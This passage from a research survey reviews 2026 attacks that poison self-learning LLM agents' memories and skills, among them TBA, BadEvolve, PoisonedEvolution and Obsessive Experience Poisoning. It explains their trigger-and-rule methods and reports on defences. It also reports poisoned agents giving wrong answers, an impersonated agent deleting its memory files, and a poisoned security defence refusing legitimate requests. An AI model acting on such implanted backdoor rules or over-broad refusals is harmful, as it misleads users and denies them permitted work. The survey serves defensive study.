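Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 350 school mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tasks that required tools. The table compares agents that learned from genuine experience with agents that learned from the attacker's cases.

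| Test | GPT-4o in a simple agent | GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 91.43% → 40.29% | 98.86% → 28.57% |
| Medicine, accuracy | 87.14% → 42.86% | 93.14% → 69.43% |
| Tool use, accuracy | 98.25% → 86.84% | 100% → 96.49% |
| Tool use, average steps per task | 1.18 → 2.87 | 1.31 → 3.08 |

Most of the attack's effect came from the warnings. With GPT-4o, the attack caused errors on 59% of the mathematics problems when the cases included a problem, a solution and a warning, and on 15% when the warning was left out.

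Wang and colleagues call the cases "clean" because the solutions are correct, which is only partly true. Of the ten cases they gave each agent, eight were stories of failure and only two showed the unusual solution working. In one published story, an agent wrongly diagnoses Crohn's disease in a patient who has ulcerative colitis, and a correction follows. The disasters are also made up. The attack is therefore much like false rewards, except that the feedback is a story instead of a number.

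The tests gave the attacker a considerable advantage. The agent was instructed to reflect on a set of incident records and find the most important principle in them. The attack worked best when all the records in the set came from the attacker, and had little effect when most were ordinary cases. It also depends on different users sharing one memory. In a busy service, an attacker would probably have to submit many more than ten cases or get their cases into the same set.

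The attack still succeeded on 47% of the mathematics problems when GPT-4o saw the attacker's cases directly, without first summarising them into a rule. Summarising raised this to 59%, whereas in *Zombie Agents* it had greatly reduced the attack's success. A summary tends to drop commands unrelated to the task, but it can strengthen a bad lesson that looks like advice about the task.

The same group also adapted the *MemoryGraft* attack to mathematics problems and measured how often the false records caused errors, which the original paper had not done. The records caused errors 53% of the time. This suggests that agents imitate such records, although the task was very different from the original.

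### Are abler agents more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable agents are easier to attack this way because they are better at reflecting and following instructions. Their results seem to support this in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 lost 70 percentage points and GPT-4o lost 51, but not on the medical questions, where GPT-5.4 lost 24 and GPT-4o lost 44.

The two models also ran in different software. GPT-4o used a simple agent, while GPT-5.4 used OpenClaw, where the attack worked through a separate module for learning skills. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw's safeguards explain its better medical result. If so, the software could also explain part of the mathematics result.

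Their comparison of five models in one setup is a fairer test. This table shows the attack success rate, which for tool use is the share of tasks with extra steps.

| Model | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 44% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58% | 50% | 73% |

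GPT-4o-mini was clearly the hardest to attack. Wang and colleagues break the chance of failure into four parts:

P(failure) ≈ P(agent saves the rule) × P(agent retrieves it) × P(agent applies it) × P(rule is wrong for the task).

On mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the intended rule 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 56%. If that rule caused all the failures, the other three parts had a combined probability of about 76% for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-4o-mini. The smaller model was therefore less likely both to learn the false lesson and to make a mistake because of it.

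Among the other four models, vulnerability did not appear to rise with ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4o, but the attack was less successful against it on all three tests. A model may need a certain level of ability to learn a false rule reliably, but the evidence doesn't show that further improvements make it more vulnerable.

Greater resistance to prompt injection can also stop some attacks before the agent learns anything. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that writes a new security rule whenever it detects an agent doing something harmful. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. When an agent running on Nvidia's Nemotron obeyed, SED correctly classified the action as harmful but often wrote a rule against adding or inviting anyone. The agent then completed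 only 18 of 50 legitimate requests of that kind, down from all 50.

GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored the hidden instruction, so SED had no harmful action to learn from. Ignoring hidden instructions wouldn't necessarily protect them from Obsessive Experience Poisoning, which doesn't require the agent to obey one. SED could also learn a bad rule without an attacker, because it sometimes misclassified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful.

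### Testing a rule before saving it

Filters that look for malicious text did little against Obsessive Experience Poisoning. A prompt filter reduced its success rate on mathematics only from 59% to 58.6%. A language model that checked users' messages and stored memories reduced it only to 40%, even though its instructions mentioned rules that work only in unusual cases. The same checker reduced the success rate of the *MemoryGraft* attack from 53% to 5%, probably because unsafe or false records are easier to recognise than a sensible rule applied too widely.

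Wang and colleagues had more success with defences that check the rule itself. One makes the agent search for a wider range of cases before it saves a lesson, and the other has several agents debate the lesson first.

| Defence | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Search for more cases | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Debate | 29% | 21% | 31% |

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to narrow SED's rules. One shows SED a similar but legitimate action alongside the harmful one. The other generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the proposed rule would block them, and has SED rewrite the rule up to twice if it is too broad. In a new set of runs with Nemotron, the agent completed 52% of legitimate requests after the attack with neither change, 82% with the added example and 88% with the automatic check. With gpt-oss-120b, it completed 44% with neither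 change, 72% with the added example and 60% with the automatic check. SED still blocked the original attack in every test.

Another approach is to keep no written rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied mistakes that arise without an attacker. An agent writes a faulty rule, acts on it, and draws another faulty rule from the result, so deleting the first one may not be enough. Their system stores only what the agent did and how it turned out, and writes new guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate than the other memory designs they tested, and the lowest average cost in model calls. Correcting a false record would also correct the agent's behaviour, as with the purchasing agent that reread its raw reports. But the false record would mislead the agent until somebody found it, as GPT-4o's errors on unsummarised cases show.

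Agents can also behave badly when the saved rule is well written. Noor and Jiang saw agents refuse legitimate requests that the rule explicitly allowed, because the requests looked too much like the original attack.

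## 2026: agents that turn past tasks into reusable skills

The rules that agents write by reflection are usually short. Some agents now also write longer files called skills, which describe how to do a whole type of task, such as editing a spreadsheet or placing an order.

### From a finished task to a skill

These systems give language models two roles, which *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the solver and the evolver. The solver carries out tasks, and the system records each one as a trajectory containing the request, the solver's steps and often whether the result was correct. The evolver reads a batch of trajectories, looks for what led to success or failure, and writes or edits a skill. The solver uses the skill in later tasks, which produce the next batch of trajectories.

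Suppose the purchasing agent works this way, and several deliveries go astray because the orders didn't give a floor number. The evolver adds a step to the ordering skill that tells the solver to include one. Now suppose seller B wants a copy of every order the company places, including those with A. B can't edit the skill, and if it hides an instruction on its product page, the solver may distrust it as text from the web. But if several successful orders included sending B a copy, the evolver might mistake that step for part of the procedure and write it into the skill. The solver would then read it alongside the company's own instructions.

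*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking who wrote the file wouldn't help, because the company's own evolver wrote it.

### Changing the record or only setting the task

Some attackers can change trajectories. In Chen and colleagues' PoisonedEvolution attack, the attacker contributes trajectories to a pool that many users share. The attacker rewrites those trajectories so that a harmful step seems to explain why a task succeeded, or so that omitting the step seems to explain why a task failed. With three altered trajectories in a batch of 30, the evolver wrote the harmful step into the skill in 546 of 600 trials on a system called SkillClaw and 369 of 600 on another called Trace2Skill. In a smaller test, the attack worked in 5 of 25 trials with one altered trajectory, 21 with two and all 25 with three. These figures only measure whether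 the harmful step appeared in the skill's text, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would act on it.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with PoisonedEvolution. Of 36 attempts using it or a similar attack called SkillJack, only three put the attacker's complete behaviour into a skill. The systems rejected 24 attempts as unsafe and kept only part of the behaviour in the other nine. But in the paper's main tests, PoisonedEvolution's success rate ranged from 7% to 94%, depending on the dataset and the system. Success seems to depend heavily on what the attacker wants the agent to learn.

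An attacker with this kind of access can fabricate the record of what the agent did. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill Injection*, fed agents conversations that included harmful replies the agents had never given, followed by praise from the user. An attacker who can only submit tasks has a harder job because the solver produces the trajectory, so the attacker has to get the solver to do the unwanted thing before the evolver can learn it.

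Attackers can also plant harmful code in a public library of skills. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that coding agents copied harmful code from a published skill into their own new skills on 20% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model. With three of the six models, agents kept copying the code after the researchers removed the published skill, because they were now copying it from their own earlier skills. A warning in the system prompt cut the rate to 6.7% or less.

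| What the attacker can do | Example | Who might be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Change trajectories | PoisonedEvolution | Someone who contributes records to a shared pool |
| Submit tasks | Trajectory Backdoor Attack | An ordinary user |
| Submit tasks with reference answers | BadEvolve | A contributor to a set of practice tasks |
| Publish a skill | EVOMAL | A contributor to a public library |

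### The Trajectory Backdoor Attack

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, August 2026) introduced the Trajectory Backdoor Attack (TBA). The backdoored agent takes an extra action when a trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker can submit tasks and read the replies but can't see the skill or the trajectories.

The attack has three parts. Each poisoned task includes examples from another task showing that the extra action is right when the trigger is present and wrong when it is absent. The attacker also includes an instruction in the task for the solver to state the rule before starting, so the trajectory contains a plain statement of it for the evolver to find. Finally, the attacker repeats the rule across varied tasks and mixes in ordinary ones, which makes the rule look generally useful. Leaving out any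 one part cut the success rate from 51.7% to between 32% and 38%.

Luo and colleagues tested TBA on SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, using questions about search results, questions about financial documents, and spreadsheet tasks. The evolver learned from 40 trajectories, half of which contained the trigger. The extra actions were harmless stand-ins, such as adding a reference number after the answer. The later test tasks contained the trigger but none of the attacker's examples.

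The table compares TBA with two simpler attacks when Qwen3-VL-235B was both solver and evolver.

| What the attacker's tasks did | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the action without explaining it | 6.1% | 18.3% |
| Stated the rule outright | 20.6% | 46.7% |
| Used all three parts of TBA | 45.6% | 51.1% |

An attacker who could write the rule directly into a finished skill succeeded 51.7% of the time, so TBA was nearly as effective as full access.

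These percentages make the attack look less reliable than it was. A test counted as a success only if the solver both took the extra action and got the original task right, and Qwen got only about half the tasks right. When it got a task with a trigger right, it also took the extra action 91% of the time with SkillOpt and 98% with Trace2Skill. This also weakens Luo and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more vulnerable. GPT-5.5's success rate was about 70% on both systems, but it also got more tasks right. Among correctly completed tasks, all four models took the extra action between 80% and 100% of the time, and this share didn't clearly rise with ability.

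With SkillOpt, five poisoned trajectories out of 40 were enough for an attack success rate of 39.4%. The rate was still between 42% and 47% after up to five further rounds of learning from clean tasks. An evolver that looks for the causes of failure is unlikely to remove a rule that never makes a task fail.

The tests of detectors were limited. OpenAI trained "safeguard" versions of its GPT-OSS models to judge whether content breaks a safety policy. Using the safeguard version reduced TBA's success from 53.9% to 43.3% for the 20-billion-parameter model but raised it from 47.8% to 51.7% for the 120-billion-parameter one. The safeguard model served as both solver and evolver, so these tests don't show how well it would work as a separate filter. Luo and colleagues also ran a program called Skill Scanner on the poisoned skills. They conclude that TBA evades such scanners, but they don't report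 how many skills it flagged. A scanner might also detect a rule that did real damage more easily than one that adds a reference number.

### BadEvolve

In Luo and colleagues' tests on spreadsheet tasks with SkillOpt, TBA succeeded 32% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Other researchers got very different results. Koh and colleagues ran TBA on the same kind of task with GPT-5.6 Luna, and it failed all 120 times. Lin and colleagues ran it with Kimi-K2.5, and it succeeded 97.3% of the time. The groups used different models and settings, and only Luo and colleagues also required a correct answer for a run to count as a success.

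Lin and colleagues' own attack, BadEvolve (November 2026), adapts its text to the system under attack. The attacker takes 20 ordinary tasks and adds to each a trigger and a passage that describes what to do when the trigger is present. The attacker improves this passage beforehand by trying it on a private copy of the system. As in TBA, the test tasks contain only the trigger, and the extra action is harmless.

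The next table gives the success rates with Kimi-K2.5, averaged over three datasets: spreadsheet tasks, questions about Wikipedia tables (WikiTQ), and questions about US Treasury documents.

| System | How it handles skills | TBA | BadEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | Combines lessons into a set of files that the solver gets by default | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| SkillGrad | Edits one skill and keeps every edit | 10.5% | 83.2% |
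| SkillOpt | Edits one skill and keeps edits that don't lower a test score | 59.2% | 84.0% |
| A-Evolve | Keeps several skills, from which the solver chooses | 50.1% | 74.6% |

BadEvolve's success rate averaged 79.6% and TBA's 37.6%. Part of the gap arose because BadEvolve tuned its text for each system and dataset, while TBA used a fixed recipe. Accuracy on clean tasks was on average only 1.1 points lower than after learning from clean tasks alone, although in one case it fell by 5.9 points. SkillOpt was the only system that tested its edits, yet both attacks succeeded most often against it. Testing on ordinary tasks can miss a rule that does nothing on them, because the rule doesn't lower the score.

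The attack probably works almost every time on some agents and hardly at all on others, rather than about four times in five on each, as the average of 79.6% might suggest. Lin and colleagues also prepared the attack on three other models and then used it against Kimi-K2.5, in 12 combinations of model, system and dataset. Each result is an average of three runs, and all 12 were either between 59% and 69% or above 96%. The attack probably worked almost every time in two or all three of the runs, and hardly at all in the others. This suggests that the solver nearly always followed the rule once it was in the skill.

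### Four places where the attack can fail

Lin and colleagues divide the attack into four stages, which they call induction, activation, following and effect:

P(success) = P(evolver writes the rule) × P(solver loads it) × P(solver follows it) × P(it has the intended effect).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. In one set of trials with SkillOpt on WikiTQ, the evolver wrote the rule in 40% of runs, and the solver then always loaded and followed it, so the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a better passage, the evolver wrote the rule in 80% of runs, and the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time.

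Evolvers sometimes left the rule out for ordinary reasons. SkillGrad's evolver noted the extra line in the solver's answers but treated the format as fine and worked on wrong answers instead. SkillOpt, which ranks proposed edits, dropped the rule because the rule didn't make answers more accurate. Koh and colleagues found similar obstacles when they poisoned the reference answers of spreadsheet tasks. SkillOpt's prompt tells the evolver not to copy specific values, such as cell addresses, and in three sampled batches the evolver never wrote the exact rule. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the evolver wrote the rule in all three batches, but in two of the three full runs SkillOpt's limit on the number of edits kept the rule out of the skill.

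Those obstacles weren't designed as defences, and they could also block useful rules. As a deliberate defence, Koh and colleagues suggest testing each edit separately. On a small set of questions, the skill scored 17% with or without the harmful rule. When the rule was combined with an unrelated useful edit, the score was 38% and the pair passed the check in all ten trials. Testing the edits separately would show that the harmful rule didn't contribute to the improvement. Even so, the rule passed by itself in three of ten trials, as did the unchanged skill, because the model's answers varied between trials, so the defender would need a larger set of questions.

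Chen and colleagues tried accepting a new step only if trajectories from at least three users supported it and no single user supplied most of the evidence. This blocked all 25 attacks in a small test, but an attacker with several accounts might get around it.

A person could also read the skill before the agent uses it. The three poisoned skills from Koh and colleagues' question-answering tests were between 629 and 1,562 words long, with the attacker's rule written openly in each. Automated reading may be less reliable. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 65 harmful trajectories and the skills that an evolver made from them. The judge flagged 98.5% of the trajectories but only 11.4% of the skills. Some of that drop may be correct, because the 65 trajectories produced 264 skills, and not every skill necessarily contained the harmful step. But the skills'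 wording also mattered. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10% when it also saw the harmless-sounding names and descriptions.

If the rule does get into a skill, the solver still has to load that skill for the rule to affect it. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests with A-Evolve, the evolver put the rule in a skill for reading tables, but the solver answered a question about a table without loading any skill. Trace2Skill offers less protection at this stage because the solver gets its skills by default. Loading skills only when a task needs them reduces exposure, and a log of what the solver loaded would help a company find the cause of strange behaviour. Deleting the original trajectories isn't enough. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the solver chose a harmful skill in ten of 25 tasks, and still did in eight of them after the researchers deleted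 the trajectories behind it.

A solver can also load a rule and not follow it, as happened once with Trace2Skill. A company can't rely on that, but it can restrict what the solver can do. Ying and colleagues blocked actions that matched a list of risky patterns, which stopped the attack in all 15 tasks tested. When they also removed suspicious skills beforehand, two attacks got through because the solver chose different skills whose actions weren't on the list. The same list did little on another system until they added patterns from the attacks it had missed. Such a list also can't stop a rule that leads to an ordinary action, like adding a line to an answer.

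The final stage matters most when the attacker wants wrong answers, because an independent check of the result can catch them. A company could also repeat a sample of tasks without the skill and compare the results. In one of Koh and colleagues' question-answering runs, deleting the rule stopped the attack completely and left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged. But the rule may remain unless someone deliberately removes it, because in two of the three runs it was in a section of the skill that SkillOpt's regular editing step isn't allowed to change.

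### Teaching an agent to give wrong answers

An extra line after a correct answer does little harm, but in a second version of BadEvolve, the rule makes the agent's answers wrong whenever the trigger is present. Lin and colleagues tested this version on WikiTQ and measured the share of questions that the agent answered correctly without the trigger but incorrectly with it.

| Model and system | TBA | BadEvolve |
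|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, A-Evolve | 42.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, A-Evolve | 3.2% | 54.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Trace2Skill | 7.1% | 34.0% |

The attacker's text presents the error as a normal last step in working out the answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly added up a motorcycle racer's victories to get 24, then added one and answered 25.

The attack worked less often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Kimi-K2.5, but it still worked more than half the time. Because each model was both solver and evolver, the results don't show whether Claude was less likely to write the rule or less likely to follow it. Changing the system lowered the attack's success rate more than changing the model did. With Kimi-K2.5, moving from A-Evolve to Trace2Skill lowered the rate by 46 points, while moving from Kimi-K2.5 to Claude on A-Evolve lowered it by 26.

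### What the attacker has to know and control

BadEvolve's attacker needs to know how the agent learns, which is a reasonable assumption for the many systems whose code is public. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the agent runs on. Attacks prepared on other models succeeded 84.6% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, compared with 81.9% in the same tests for attacks prepared on Kimi-K2.5 itself. But the attacker's private copy of the agent always used the same learning system as the target, and the attacker had the clean tasks the agent would learn from.

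Lin and colleagues also let the attacker set the reference answers for its own tasks. This matters only when the goal is to produce wrong answers. When the attack only added a harmless extra line, the reference answers were correct, so a company that checked every answer would find nothing wrong. To teach wrong answers, the attacker supplied false reference answers, which made the solver's mistakes look like successes. A company that worked out its own reference answers would probably remove much of the evidence for the rule.

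The agents learned from 20 poisoned tasks and 40 or 50 clean ones, so about 30% of the tasks were poisoned. A contributor to a small set of practice tasks might be able to supply that large a share, but an ordinary customer of a busy service would find it much harder. The attacker also has to get the trigger into a later task, for example by sending the company a table with a particular caption.

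It is also uncertain how well these attacks would work with a dangerous rule. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 wrote a rule about turning off security checks into the skill in 24 of 25 trials, but it wrote one about downloading software from a different source in only 7 of 25. TBA and BadEvolve used extra actions that a cautious model would be unlikely to reject.

### A learning attack or a lasting prompt injection?

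Both TBA and BadEvolve begin with text that gets the solver to do something, which looks like prompt injection. But their lasting effect depends on learning, because it would disappear if the system couldn't learn, which is the test from the start of this account. If the evolver couldn't save anything, the solver would still take the extra action on the attacker's own tasks, because those tasks call for it, but it would have no reason to do so on later tasks, which contain only the trigger.

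The solver may not have made a mistake, because the attacker's text is part of a user's request, and users are entitled to say how they want their own tasks done. The error comes later, when the evolver turns one user's request into a rule for everybody. A filter that looks for instructions where they don't belong, such as hidden in a web page, might therefore miss the attacker's text.

The attacks differ in how much the agent has to infer. On Trace2Skill, stating the rule worked nearly as well as TBA's examples, so most of what the evolver learned may have come from reading the rule. The attack by Koh and colleagues did not include the rule, so the evolver had to infer it from the false reference answers, which makes this attack a clearer case of a contextual learning trap.

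SkillPoison is harder to classify because its trajectories are real and contain no commands, but the evolver learned the wrong lesson only when the attacker added an explanation. The attacker selects successful trajectories and adds notes that credit the success to a particular habit, which was right for those tasks but is wrong for others. In one test of whether one sentence follows from another, this reduced the agent's accuracy from 94% to 24%. Without the notes, accuracy was 96%.

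## 2026: general defences and evidence from deployed systems

Most of the defences so far each protect one kind of learning. AT-DPT's training helps against false rewards, trimming limits the damage from flipped preference labels, and markers help a prompt optimiser distinguish fake scores from real ones. Franklin and colleagues suggest defences for all six of their trap classes, but most of these defences check one input at a time. They don't rate how well each defence would protect learning, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each one would work.

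| Proposal | How it would work | Use against corrupted learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks or on written principles | Some, if the examples include false feedback |
| Source filters | Software judges a source's credibility before the agent reads it | Some, if it also judges the people who send ratings and tasks |
| Content scanners | Software looks for hidden instructions in a page | Little, because a false rating contains no instructions |
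| Output monitors | Software suspends an agent whose behaviour changes suspiciously | Some, but a gradual change may go unnoticed |
| Reputation scores | Websites that have hosted malicious content get a low score | Little, if the attacker is an ordinary user |
| Citations | The agent names the sources of its claims | Some, if its saved lessons name their sources too |

Franklin and colleagues also want benchmarks, web standards for content meant for AI, and clearer law on who is liable when a compromised agent commits a financial crime. Their list doesn't include testing a lesson before the system saves it or removing a bad one afterwards, but other researchers have worked on both.

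### Deciding whose feedback counts

A customer can reasonably tell an agent how to handle their own order, but not other customers' orders. Chen and colleagues, who designed the PoisonedEvolution attack on shared skills, therefore argue that a system should treat turning a record into a skill as a question of permission, and decide it by where the record came from. Their rule that at least three users must support a new step stopped every attack in a small test. Its drawback is that a useful lesson known to only one customer has to wait until two others run into the same problem. Measurements of this drawback are hard to find.

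Fake accounts threaten any rule of this kind. Franklin and colleagues cite attacks on navigation apps in which fake drivers supplied false traffic data, which could send real drivers into a jam.

Agents can have difficulty recognising even one person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, Discord access and lasting memory, and had 20 researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner on Discord. The agent rejected the impersonation in the channel where the two had already talked, because the researcher's user ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel it accepted the name and, when asked, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. Giving the agent its owner's permanent ID would help on Discord, though other platforms may not have a reliable equivalent. The researcher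 tested commands rather than feedback, but an agent that can't recognise its owner also can't give the owner's ratings extra weight.

### Limiting how far one source can move the learner

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, limit an attacker's influence by training many models instead of one. They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part, and have the models vote on every token of the answer. A false example affects only one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading token has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, an attacker who changes k examples can't alter the result as long as

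V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The 2 is there because a vote that moves from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If 100 models split 70 to 30, the gap is 40, so the result is safe against 19 changed examples.

A company often cares less about small changes in wording than about one harmful result, such as a payment to the wrong account. Ghitu and Wicker's main contribution is a way to calculate how many examples an attacker must change to get that particular result. Suppose 60 models vote for the right account, 30 for leaving the account blank and 10 for the attacker's account, and ties go to the right account. The attacker must change at least 16 votes to leave the account blank, and at least 26 to get the money.

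In tests with actual backdoor attacks, this kind of voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that many models have to run for every answer. Retraining only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee. Voting would probably also suppress true lessons that only a few users had taught.

The guarantees cover fairly small attacks. In one result, more than 90% of the outputs tested were safe from a chosen harmful change when the attacker could alter nine training examples, whereas the attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* used 100 or more. The guarantees were also much weaker for DPO than for ordinary training on example answers, which is a problem for companies that learn from ratings. A company could strengthen the defence by putting all the ratings from one account in the same part of the data. A hundred false ratings from that account would then change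 only one vote, so the attacker would need many accounts.

A similar approach can protect the documents that a system looks up. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a method that forms different subsets of the documents and gives the model the most robust one. Using more and larger subsets improves protection but takes more time, and the method stops working when too many of the documents are poisoned.

### Testing a lesson on new tasks

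A filter that checks one record at a time can't detect whether the records as a whole are typical. Suppose somebody sends the purchasing agent ten true reports of late deliveries by seller A, all from the week of a snowstorm. The agent may conclude that A is always late. The filter will pass all ten reports because each is true and only the selection is misleading.

Obsessive Experience Poisoning exploits this weakness, although its attacker also invents disasters to go with the unusual cases. The language-model checker that Wang and colleagues tested kept four other attacks below 15% on mathematics problems but was much less effective against this one.

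Wang and colleagues describe the apparent success of the attacker's method as an average. If a share α of the cases that the agent reviews come from the attacker, the method seems to work at a rate of

α × (success rate on the attacker's cases) + (1 − α) × (success rate on ordinary cases).

Suppose a method works on all of the attacker's cases but only 10% of ordinary ones. An agent that sees only the attacker's cases will think the method always works. If half the cases it sees are ordinary, the method will seem to work 55% of the time. But if the agent first tries the method on 20 ordinary tasks it hasn't seen before, the method should fail on about 18.

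Searching for more cases before saving a lesson only partly stopped the attack. Wang and colleagues think the warnings of disaster still made some agents overcautious. The search also takes extra work for every lesson, including the good ones.

A test on ordinary tasks is much less likely to catch a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one task in 1,000, a random sample of 100 tasks has less than a 10% chance of including it.

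It takes less work to check a lesson against its evidence. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTxn, a system that saves a new value only if the value appears in the evidence cited for it. This should stop an agent from saving a delivery date it made up, but not from drawing too broad a conclusion from a real one.

### A security system that learned too broad a rule

Defences that learn also need this kind of testing. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SED because attackers can keep adjusting their methods until they get past a fixed defence. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a rule that describes the danger, the signs to look for and the right response. Before later tasks, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's system prompt.

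In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 49% of the time without SED and 0.42% with it. With SED, the agent still completed about 90% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, its score on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.1%.

But Noor and Jiang showed in November 2026 that a single successful injection could lead SED to write a rule that blocked legitimate requests. The injection had got the agent to add an outsider to a Slack channel.

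They ran the experiment ten times with this attack and ten times without it. In both conditions, SED had already learned from a different, ordinary injection. Each run included five legitimate requests to add or invite people and four unrelated tasks. The agent's model was Nvidia's Nemotron.

| Result over ten runs | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
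| Runs with at least one refusal | 0 | 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | All | All |

SED also blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts after the attack. A company that tested only its security, or only unrelated tasks, would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

The size of the effect varied. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, compared with 36% in the first. Repeating the attack didn't make the rule broader. As the agent went on to do harmless tasks, its success rate recovered to between 60% and 65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

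Noor and Jiang's automatic check on new rules is an example of testing a lesson before saving it. SED proposed 25 rules in the ten runs with the check. Fifteen were already narrow enough, the check led SED to narrow nine others, and one stayed too broad. The agent then completed 88% of legitimate requests, much better than 52%, but still left about one in eight undone.

More direct attacks on SED failed. Fake receipts claiming that something harmful had happened did not fool its judge in any of ten attempts, because the judge checked what the agent had actually done. SED also detected the harm in all three cases where the researchers split it into innocent-looking steps.

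The successful attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b each did so in seven of eight Slack tests, but the other three models resisted, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose predecessor Le and colleagues had found easy to attack. The agents that most need a defence like SED are probably also the ones that attackers can most easily use to corrupt it.

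Poisoning such defences may commonly make them refuse too often. Noor and Jiang cite tests of Membrane, another defence that learns from experience. A 20% poisoning rate barely changed how often attacks got through (from 2.1% to 2.5%), but false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can also poison safety classifiers that developers update rapidly in response to new attacks.

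### Tracing a lesson to its source

An agent can lose track of where a lesson came from when it summarises. For example, it might read a document from an outside seller and save a summary. In a later session it may load only the summary, which looks like its own work.

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin to each memory and carries that record over to anything the agent derives from it. A summary of an untrusted document would therefore still count as untrusted, and the system would refuse a sensitive action based on it. This could be inconvenient for a purchasing agent, which must rely on sellers' documents for prices and might need a person's approval for many ordinary orders.

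Ying and colleagues want skills to keep similar links to the records they were made from. A language model flagged the harmful records far more often than the resulting skills, so checking the records may be more useful than rereading the skill.

Knowing the source also makes it easier to clean up after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of restoring a poisoned memory. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. A set of content detectors scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. The detectors look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, so they miss false statements that sound plausible.

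Deleting memories by source doesn't work when the harmful text is part of an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove the harmful part without also losing the true part. The recovery tool in memorywire sets such entries aside for a person to review, which is slow but avoids losing good information.

### Undoing a lesson

An agent that tries to remove a bad memory may remove good ones too. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 310 cases and 24 combinations of model, agent software and memory system. In one case, an attacker's document contains payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and in July it sends a payment to the wrong account.

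The harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked the agents in general terms to clean up, without saying which memory was bad. The agents removed or corrected the harmful content and kept all the memories they needed in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Switching the memory system while keeping the same model and agent software changed this rate by as much as 41 percentage points.

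The downside of deletion also depends on how much material goes into each memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a system had to forget 1% of the turns in ten long conversations, along with every memory derived from those turns.

| How the system made its memories | Memories lost | Question-answering score (F1) before and after |
|---|---|---|
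| From four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |
| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |

The first result is about what one would expect by chance. If each turn has a 1% chance of deletion, a memory based on four turns has a 3.9% chance of losing at least one. The scores were measured before the system rebuilt any memories from the remaining text, so some of the loss may be temporary. Still, a company that expects to delete data should probably keep its agent's memories small.

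Some systems are built to handle corrections. *When Evidence Changes* describes one called MemTX. When the agent withdraws a belief, MemTX repairs the memories derived from it. MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while the agent is relying on unconfirmed beliefs, because deleting a false lesson won't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

An agent can also save no lesson and reread the current records before each task, as the purchasing agent did at the start. *When Evidence Changes* found that when the records were short, rereading them was cheaper than every memory system it tested. Rereading would presumably become expensive for a company with thousands of deliveries.

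If a model's unwanted learning is in its weights, the simplest remedy is to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Doing so means the developer also loses any useful changes made since that version.

### Incidents in deployed products

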